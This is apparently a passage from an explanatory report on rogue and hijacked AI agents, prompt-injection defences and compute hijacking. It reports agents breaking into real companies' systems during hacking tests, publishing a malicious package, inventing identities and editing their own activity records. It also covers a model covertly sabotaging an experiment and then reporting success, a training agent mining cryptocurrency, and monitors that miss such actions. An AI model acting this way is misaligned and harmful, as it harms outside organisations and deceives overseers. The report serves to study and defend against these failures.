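The same report covers 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 of which were attempted attacks. The agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues saw similarities to OpenAI's agents but not enough to attribute the requests to OpenAI with confidence. Other companies' models have also tried to bypass website restrictions. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, though volunteers who studied the runs couldn't establish that any attempt had succeeded.

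Passwords and keys left in public are another difficult case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI's agents read US Census Bureau data with publicly exposed keys and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access at either agency. The agents did nothing wrong by reading the Census Bureau data if the bureau meant anyone to use the keys, but they had no authorisation if someone had published their own key by accident.

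### More than 100 notices

OpenAI began a wide review of its agents' activity after several of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, as Zahn reported in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected the work to take months. The Hugging Face break-in was still the most serious incident it had found.

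The notices cover a much broader category than data theft. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's term for it, "misaligned agent activity". The Straits Times reported that the known incidents ranged from spam-like messages on websites to the Hugging Face break-in. One person briefed on the review put the number of incidents at about two dozen in mid-September, and it kept rising as staff worked through the logs. Much of the activity was already months old, so the increase reflects the progress of the search more than new activity by the agents.

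### Which defences work in which case

No single defence covers all four cases. The four most common ones help as follows:

| Defence | Hijacked agent | Criminal's agent | Accidental leak | Data nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the thief can get | Limits what a stolen account opens, if the victim applies it | Limits what the agent can leak | Helps unless the agent finds a flaw or another password |
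| Separating trusted from untrusted text | Strong protection | No help | No help | No help |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Strong protection if they cover every channel | Let the victim block or notice large transfers | Stop posts to unapproved sites | Keep the agent away from other people's systems |
| Human confirmation | Helps if the user reads what she approves | No help: the criminal approves | Helps if the screen shows the recipient and contents | Helps with one agent, but not with billions of runs |

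Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its current task needs. An agent clearing a backlog of email rarely needs the user's tax returns, and if it can't open them, it can't leak them, either by mistake or because a thief is directing it. The same rule would keep users' images away from any training agent that can post to the web. Least privilege would have done less to protect the Medicare portal, because the agent had no account there. Services Australia had no permissions to take away and could only fix the flaw.

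Separating trusted from untrusted text works only against injections, but it can work very well. Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a system with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other has no tools and extracts items such as a date or an address from the untrusted material. Software around them records where each item came from and checks it against a set of rules before any tool runs. For example, if a stranger's email supplied the address, a rule can stop the tax returns from being sent there.

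CaMeL solved 77% of *AgentDojo*'s tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same agent without the defence, a much smaller loss than the detector caused for GPT-4o. The proof holds only for the rules that somebody has written, and a company with hundreds of tools would need many. CaMeL would have made no difference to the 53 images or the Medicare portal, because no attacker had planted text in either case.

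Limits on outgoing traffic help in more cases, but are harder to get right. OpenAI explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people click through them without reading. OpenAI's alternative is to let an agent load an address automatically only if that exact address was already public on the web. An address that an attacker has filled with someone's private data won't already be public, so the agent warns the user instead of loading it.

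That check would not have kept the agent away from the Medicare portal, whose address was public. OpenAI could have run the test on saved copies of web pages, as developers can whenever a test doesn't need live data. But testing an agent only on saved pages can't show how it would behave on the real web, and customers want agents that can use the real web.

Human confirmation becomes less reliable as the number of decisions grows. The mailbox user can check one email with an attachment before it is sent, but probably not forty in a row with the same care. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach while looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no staff could have approved every step of those runs in advance. A developer working at that scale has to set limits before the runs start and have software stop agents that cross them.

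## Rogue agent behaviour

Nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal, and press reports call such agents "rogue". Some security guidance uses the same word for agents that an attacker controls. People can therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether the agent went rogue.

### Competing definitions

Google has one of the broadest definitions, using "rogue actions" for operations that don't match the user's intent, whether because of model error or prompt injection. This is useful to a company that runs a mailbox agent, because requiring approval for outgoing mail can stop the agent from sending out private documents, such as tax returns, in either case. The definition is less useful for deciding who is at fault. It also considers only the user, and an agent that breaks into a website to answer a question may be doing what its user wants while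 harming the website's owner.

OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents, drawing on more than 100 experts. One entry is titled "Rogue Agents", and summaries of it differ on whether an attacker must have compromised the agent first. A count of incidents under that heading could therefore include or exclude hijacked agents, depending on which summary it relied on.

When AI developers write about rogue agent behaviour, they mostly mean harm without an attacker. Anthropic (2025) limited a report on "sabotage risk" to harm that comes largely from a model's own actions, and left out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central part. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it pursues its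 own motivation against the user's instructions. Misalignment in general is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer or user intends.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word "unsanctioned" rather than "rogue". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Both terms avoid suggesting a rebellion, which few of the known incidents resemble.

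### Three questions

Most cases can be sorted with three questions:

1. Was there an attacker? If an outsider steered the agent, the case is a hijack. If the user asked for the harm, it is misuse.
2. If there was no attacker, did the agent have evidence that the action wasn't allowed? This could be a stated rule, a refused login or a sign that a system belongs to a stranger. Without such evidence, the case is an error.
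3. Did the agent go ahead despite the evidence? If it stopped, the case is a near miss. If it carried on, the case is misalignment.

An agent that manages a mailbox has been hijacked if it forwards tax returns on a stranger's instructions. If it sends a contract to the wrong client because two clients share a surname, it has made an error. If the server refuses to open a folder and the agent logs in with a colleague's password, its behaviour is misaligned, because the refusal was evidence that it did not have permission.

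Lynch and colleagues also distinguish ordinary mistakes from cases where an agent knowingly overrides a limit, because the two need different safeguards. A clearer screen may prevent a mix-up between clients, but it won't stop an agent that understands the limit and ignores it.

The second question is about evidence because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, but investigators can usually tell from the logs what information the model had. That evidence can be less than an explicit ban. Anthropic calls an agent "reckless" if it ignores either stated or commonsense limits on its actions, as hugobowne explains in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*.

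The test is whether the agent had authority to act, so an action can count as misalignment even if many people would approve of it. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the agent found the evidence and passed it to the lawyer handling the company's closure. The founder told it to stop, but it later warned the investors as well. This counts as misalignment because the founder hadn't authorised either warning, even though he was the wrongdoer.

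### Break-ins during hacking tests

The best-documented cases come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic's prompts wrongly described a simulation without internet access, and none of them stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic has now described four incidents, each with a different model:

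- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
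- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the machine, attacked its neighbours on the network and got into one real company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

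The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its July review and found it in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done, and found no other case as serious as these four.

Anthropic's interpretation changed between its two reports. On July 30, it described the three incidents then known as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic largely accepted the models' explanation that they thought the internet was part of the exercise. It also found it encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

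By September 9, Anthropic had withdrawn the first claim and weakened the second. It conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. When Anthropic replayed the point where the research model had stopped, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

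The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the attack, the model's reasoning had clearly interpreted them that way in about 1% of cases. Early on, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was fake and never seriously reconsidered.

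Google and Meta had similar incidents, but far fewer details are public. Both involved Irregular, the outside firm that had built Anthropic's tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. In May, a misconfigured test that should have been offline let one of Google's Gemini models reach the internet. The model entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing credentials. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed its internal systems. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta hasn't named the company or explained what the model changed.

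There was no attacker in either case, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence the models had about who owned the systems. Investigators would need to know this because guessing passwords, which would be damning in an agent booking a holiday, is part of the job in a hacking exercise.

### The UK study

AISI found more deceptive behaviour in its own hacking tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a challenge with seven models. AISI ran the tests to compare two practice networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

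In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one agent, so the number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions.

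That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

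AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists this among the factors in AISI's technical report that may have contributed to the agents' behaviour. It is a weak excuse for deceiving a stranger, because most people would know this is forbidden without a written rule. But AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real, and its evidence is mixed.

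Pinsent Masons also notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new models. That seems unlikely in the case of this report, because AISI has no model to sell and admitted that it had granted internet access without monitoring the tests as they ran.

An agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read them. If another company's programming agent had followed them, a rogue agent would have hijacked that company's agent. The answer to the first question can therefore depend on whose agent the investigator is examining.

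### Rogue behaviour in ordinary tasks

All of these agents were told to hack something, but most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 came from routine tasks. Search Engine Journal describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool and got an error. It found a flaw in the university's server, ran commands there and finished its calculation. In another, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, so the model went to the real website and submitted the real form.

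The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been instructed not to submit anything destructive, but it wasn't barred from submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Even so, the model was on a live police page about an unsolved murder, which gave it some reason not to submit invented testimony.

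| Incident | Attacker? | Evidence that the action wasn't allowed | Did the agent go ahead? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mailbox agent forwards tax returns | Yes | Not needed to classify it | Yes | Hijack |
| Haiku 4.5 submits a form too early, expecting another page | No | It had to stop before the last step, but took this for an earlier one | Yes | Error |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | No | Common sense, and a ban on destructive submissions | Yes | Error or misalignment |
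| Mythos Preview runs commands on a university's server | No | It could get in only by exploiting a flaw | Yes | Misalignment |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | No | It recognised a real company and had no permission from it | Yes | Misalignment |
| The research model attacks its target's neighbours | No | Mixed at first, clear later | Yes, until it recognised a real company | Misalignment, then a stop |

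Other agents have misbehaved outside developers' tests. Lynch and colleagues mention one that offered a code change to matplotlib, a software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to get the decision reversed.

The largest collection of such cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera. It counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved, and warns of harm to production environments, the live systems on which a business runs. The count excludes hijacked agents, but it doesn't separate mistakes from cases in which an agent ignored a limit. It also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents did the same work without trouble. Cyera sells security products, including one named Agent Guardian, and profits if companies worry about their agents. The cases still merit attention, but Cyera's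 commercial interest is a reason to check how it chose them before relying on the total.

### Why did the agents go ahead?

Badly configured tests are the simplest explanation for how the models reached real companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta all had trouble with test environments from the same supplier, and sealed networks would have kept every one of those models away from real companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the "evaluation supply chain" and that the models didn't decide to break out.

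This explains how the models could reach strangers' systems, but not why they attacked them. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and two models still targeted real people or organisations. Some of AISI's prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

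Another explanation is that the models sincerely thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic had told them they were, and much of their training takes place in simulated settings, which may incline them to assume they are in one when unsure. To test this, Anthropic went back to points in the transcripts, changed what the model saw and let it continue.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model then did |
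|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted out of bounds about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems it could touch | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in 40% if it came three steps earlier |
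| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of the company's years in business | Engaged with the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that forbade access | Engaged with it in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Research model | Offered a way to give up without penalty | Always gave up within four steps of losing its target |

Stronger signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 said but had little effect on what it did. This suggests recklessness rather than only a mistaken belief that the internet was fake, although the model mostly stood down when Anthropic removed all doubt. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise, so the issue in its case was permission. The research model seems to have continued partly because it had no way to stop. The three models needed different remedies, which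 a single label would hide.

Anthropic points out a weakness in the replays. Each starts in the middle of an attack, so a model may continue mainly because the earlier steps were already harmful. The scope reminder's effect faded after only a few steps of the model's own activity, which suggests the same thing.

Some of the remedies take little effort. In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to check that every challenge has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent no guidance on whether it may use the connection.

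The last explanation is that the behaviour comes from training. Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding high scores, and some tasks contain flaws that let a model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares the October cases to reward hacking, because a model that gets round an obstacle may follow the literal wording of its task while defeating the task's purpose.

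Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. Cheating in training can therefore produce such behaviour, but it is less clear that it caused the real incidents. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few percent of Mythos 5's training runs and became rarer as training went on, which would be unexpected if training had been rewarding them.

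Anthropic found no single root cause but admitted one probable mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the version without those exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving them out made Mythos 5 worse. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

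Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and AI graders did much of the scoring. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

### From tests to ordinary use

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic counted actions such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system as severely harmful.

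An AI auditor ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates than these. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake, so it is hard to know what the same model would do to a real company. The large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is more reliable than any of the three percentages.

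The chance that an agent does harm of this kind on an ordinary task depends on how often it gets into a situation where it could, how often it then goes ahead, and how often the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose that in one task in 10,000, an agent can finish only by doing something forbidden. If it tries to do so 30% of the time and the safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, the chance of harm is 0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.1, or three in a million. A company whose agents handle ten million tasks a day would still have about 30 cases daily.

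The tests give only a rough estimate of how often agents misbehave under the tested conditions. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation arise in practice. AISI can't say how likely the behaviour is outside testing, and has seen no clear sign of it there.

Anthropic has better information about safeguards. The hacking filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described an attack. That is reassuring about hackers who use Claude, but not about an agent filling in a government form, because nothing in that task would trigger a hacking filter. The filter in Claude Code that checks each action before it runs would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Much of the research model's attack looked like its assigned exercise.

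Models also cross limits outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave them ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate of trying to get out, at 70% of runs. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In the hacking simulation, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in 27% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A model's record in one kind of work is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

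Tests with reduced safeguards are best read as warnings about what a model may do if the other protections fail. They don't measure how often a customer's mailbox agent will misbehave. Customers could estimate that only if developers published how many tasks their agents complete in normal use and how many of those go wrong.

### Is a rogue agent like an insider?

Security teams use the term "insider threat" for people who harm an organisation through access that the organisation gave them. Agents can pose a similar problem, because a company gives an agent an account and permissions, and often supervises it less as it proves useful. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, but also says the model worked with more autonomy than its predecessors and was better able to get round restrictions.

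Rogue agents can be compared to employees even though they lack personal motives. Companies already worry about careless employees as well as malicious ones. Narrow permissions, a second person's approval for serious actions and good logs limit both. An agent that uses a colleague's password to finish a job is more like an overzealous employee than a spy. Axios noted that the models at Anthropic and OpenAI stayed focused on their assigned tests and didn't seem to pursue goals of their own.

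Looking for human motives won't help a company detect a rogue agent. Debts, grudges and sudden wealth can give away a dishonest employee, but an agent has none of these. The threat of dismissal or prison probably doesn't deter it either. An agent without a grudge may still hide what it has done. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but in AISI's tests an agent running Mythos 5 invented identities and altered the record of its own activity. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

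A few simulated cases more closely resemble sabotage by an insider acting on principle. Lynch and colleagues tested each of 12 models 20 times in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly, for instance by making the experiment ineffective and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though they often blocked or changed the experiment openly. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke such failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that model suspected a test in 12 of its runs. The result shows that covert sabotage can happen in a simulation, but it can't be used to rank the models.

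Agents also differ from employees in being copies of one another. Four runs of Opus 4.7 given the same assignment all broke into the same wrong company, which four employees wouldn't normally do. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Approval from a second copy of the same model is therefore much weaker protection than approval from a second person.

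The comparison to an insider mostly fails for the victims. Services Australia had never given OpenAI's agent an account, and the security company that Mythos 5 entered did not know about the test, so to them the agent was an ordinary intruder. Only the developer or a company that deploys the agent can treat it as an insider and decide what it may access.

Those companies also have to decide how far to trust an agent's explanation of its own actions. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

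## Compute hijacking

In most known cases of compute hijacking, criminals use expensive machines or AI models without permission and leave the owner to pay. A rogue agent can also do this in the middle of an ordinary task. Compute hijacking takes three main forms:

- A thief uses a stolen key to run AI models on someone else's account. Security researchers often call this LLMjacking, after "large language model".
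- An intruder takes over servers or AI chips and runs his own programs on them, often to mine cryptocurrency.
- An agent takes computing power for its own use, for instance by switching to a colleague's cloud account when its budget runs out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also made use of outside servers.

A compute hijacker needs the service to keep working, unlike an attacker who overloads it to shut it down. Hijacking can still deny the owner access, because a thief who uses up an account's quota locks the owner out of her models. *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques run by the non-profit MITRE, therefore classes compute hijacking as an attack on availability.

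An attacker can also run up a shop's bill with valid requests, such as thousands of long questions to its public chatbot. This is not hijacking, because the attacker gets nothing he can use or sell. A customer who has the shop's agent do his programming work is harder to classify, since he too is allowed to talk to it. He is still hijacking it, because the shop offered its computing power only for questions about orders.

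A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a copy on his own machines indefinitely. If he steals only a key, he gets the model's answers until the owner cancels it, but he can partly reproduce the model by training another one on those answers, which is called distillation. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that rival states can use resold access to do this cheaply.

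### From a leaked key to a bill

LLMjacking usually goes like this:

1. The key leaks. A developer may leave it in public code or an unprotected shared folder, or malicious software may copy it from her machine. In the first attack to get the name, which Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described for the security company Sysdig, the thieves took cloud credentials from a web server with a flaw dating from 2021.
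2. The thief tests the key to find out which models it opens and how much he can use them. Brucato's thieves had a script that checked credentials for ten AI services.
3. He adds the key to a pool behind a proxy, a server that passes buyers' requests on to the AI companies. The buyers never see the stolen keys.
4. The buyers pay the reseller, sometimes 70% to 90% less than the standard subscription price, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026), from a company that sells login software.
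5. The AI company charges the owner of the key. Many providers set no limit on use and bill at the end of a cycle, so she may first learn of the theft from the invoice.

Unit 42 has seen thieves connect an exposed key to a resale service within minutes. An old key can also become valuable without a new leak if it gains access to AI models. KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico that faced a huge bill for AI models after thieves stole its Google key. News reports blamed a default setting that can let old, publicly exposed keys for services such as Maps also access Google's Gemini models.

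Some thieves don't need a key because owners leave their model servers exposed or weakly protected. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported that a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar targeted such servers and had its own marketplace for reselling the access.

Besides stealing access from other customers, resellers use fraudulent accounts or share one account among many buyers, according to SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company. SOCRadar also found that they secretly substitute a cheaper model in nearly half of requests. Resellers can read everything their buyers send, and ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* notes that they can also sell these prompts for distillation. A programmer who buys discounted access may therefore be giving his employer's code to criminals.

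### What stolen access costs

Brucato calculated a worst case for Claude 2, an Anthropic model already being replaced in May 2024. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, or $0.016 on average. Amazon's cloud allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute, and Brucato assumed that the thief used four of its regions at once:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

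Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the current price of the company's leading public model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The average is $0.024 per thousand, so with the same limits the bill would be:

500 × $0.024 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $69,120 a day

Limits differ between accounts and may have changed since 2024, so this is only an illustration. The even split between input and output is also doubtful, because an agent's prompt grows with every step and input usually far exceeds output. If nine tokens in ten were input, the bill would fall to $32,256 a day. It would fall further if the thief's requests repeated earlier text, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from a previous request.

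At 70% to 90% off, the reseller would collect about $7,000 to $21,000 for the $69,120 of use. That is much less than the owner loses, but the reseller has paid little or nothing for the access.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) updated Brucato's estimate four months later for a more expensive model. The table lists both estimates alongside bills that victims received.

| Source | What the figure covers | Loss | Calculated or charged |
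|---|---|---|---|
| Brucato | Claude 2, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Calculated |
| Sysdig | Claude 3 Opus, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Calculated |
| Sysdig | One victim, 2024 | $30,000 in three hours | Charged |
| KPMG | The team in Mexico, which usually paid $180 a month | Over $82,000 in 48 hours | Charged |
| Okta | An organisation that tests AI, 2026 | $600,000 in AI credits | Charged |
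| Unit 42 | One of its clients, 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Charged |

The Mexican team lost about $41,000 a day, close to Brucato's estimate. The victim who lost $30,000 in three hours lost money at more than twice the rate of Sysdig's later estimate, so the "worst-case" estimates aren't upper limits. At $69,120 a day, a thief would run up the bill of nearly $1 million in about two weeks.

Okta also mentions a loss of nearly $1 million, but this is probably the same case. These figures show how large a loss can be, but nobody has published a typical one. Sysdig, Unit 42 and Okta all sell products that protect against such thefts, so they have a reason to publicise the largest losses.

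Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting the money back, and that a bill like this can bankrupt a small business. According to Okta, some AI companies now log out affected users automatically and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

### Mining on other people's machines

Before criminals had AI models to steal, they mostly used hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means doing calculations that validate a currency's transactions, in return for new coins. It takes a lot of electricity and hardware, so it is much more profitable when someone else pays for them. Security companies call this crime cryptojacking.

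The powerful chips that run AI models can also mine some cryptocurrencies, which makes the machines that contain them better targets for hijackers. MITRE lists a campaign called ShadowRay, in which attackers mined on the graphics chips of machines they had broken into. Some mining programs also find and shut down rival miners on the same machine.

Palo Alto Networks notes that cryptojacking doesn't take data or lock files, though it slows machines down and raises power costs. The break-in can still be more serious than the mining. A stolen key may give access only to a set of models, but someone who can install a miner on a server can often install other programs or read its files. An owner who only removes the miner may leave the intruder with access to the server.

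### The ROME case

An agent can also start mining cryptocurrency without an intruder, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on a model called ROME. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training ROME to write software and carry out other long tasks, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred across different training runs.

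They then compared the times of the alerts with their own records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs recorded it starting the steps that led to the traffic. They reported that the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used chips reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency, although none of the task prompts included a request for either.

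The researchers observed these events, but they inferred that the behaviour arose spontaneously during training. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools. An instrumental step normally helps to achieve some other goal, but mining coins doesn't help fix a program. According to the paper, the activity wasn't necessary for the tasks, and it took computing power away from training.

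The logs make an ordinary break-in unlikely, because the agent itself started the relevant steps. But a file or software package in one of its tasks could still have contained hidden instructions or a mining program. If so, ROME was hijacked rather than rogue. Knowing whose account was due to receive the coins would help, but the paper doesn't report this. It also doesn't report how many episodes involved mining or how much computing power the agent used, so the case is good evidence that something went wrong but gives little indication of how often training produces such behaviour.

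If the researchers are right, this was compute hijacking caused by rogue behaviour. The agent had permission to use the chips, but only for its training tasks, so it was more like the customer who got free programming from a shop than a thief with a stolen key.

The researchers responded by adding safety examples to ROME's training. In one type of example, the agent could take a shortcut on a programming task by changing protected system files, but the reference answer completes the task without changing them.

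### Why companies handle it as fraud

A thief can steal computing power without reading any files or generating harmful text. In 2024 Sysdig traced some requests to someone at a Russian university who was using stolen Amazon credentials to get Claude's help with a student project, a chatbot for looking up timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, so this use was unauthorised, but the request contained nothing for a content safeguard to block.

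About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined were role-play. Sysdig could read them only because the thieves used accounts that recorded prompts, and some thieves avoid such accounts. The sample therefore probably excludes more careful criminals, who may well have had worse purposes.

The account owner's complaint is about the bill, as it would be with a stolen bank card. KPMG, describing the theft of AI keys, calls the thief a "fraudster" and his use of the models "fraudulent". Amazon Web Services' *Resource Hijacking* puts stolen model use under a heading that MITRE also uses for cryptocurrency mining. It makes sense for the people who deal with fraudulent charges and misused accounts to take the lead. Training the model to refuse more dangerous requests would do little for the owner, who also has to pay for the thief's harmless ones.

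### Who is behind a stolen key

LLMjacking is more than a fraud problem, because stolen access also hides who is misusing a model. When an AI company finds an account being used to produce malware, it can ban the customer. But if the requests came through a stolen key, the customer is a victim too, and the culprit can continue with another stolen key.

Proxies make the culprit even harder to find. They spread requests over different accounts and cloud companies, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. An AI company may then see a few suspicious requests in each account, mixed with the work of ordinary programmers. Microsoft has alleged that a group used keys stolen from its US customers to run a "hacking-as-a-service" scheme, with a proxy that concealed where the requests came from.

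The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar connection on November 24, 2026, when it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NCSC officials said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to models through an API, the connection that programs use to reach a model. A key stolen from one company could therefore help a criminal attack another company cheaply.

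The statement doesn't establish how many of the attacks used resold access, or how much of that access was stolen. Attackers can also use open models instead of resold access. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that many attackers did well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Closing down the resellers wouldn't stop those attackers, but it would make the best commercial models harder to use anonymously.

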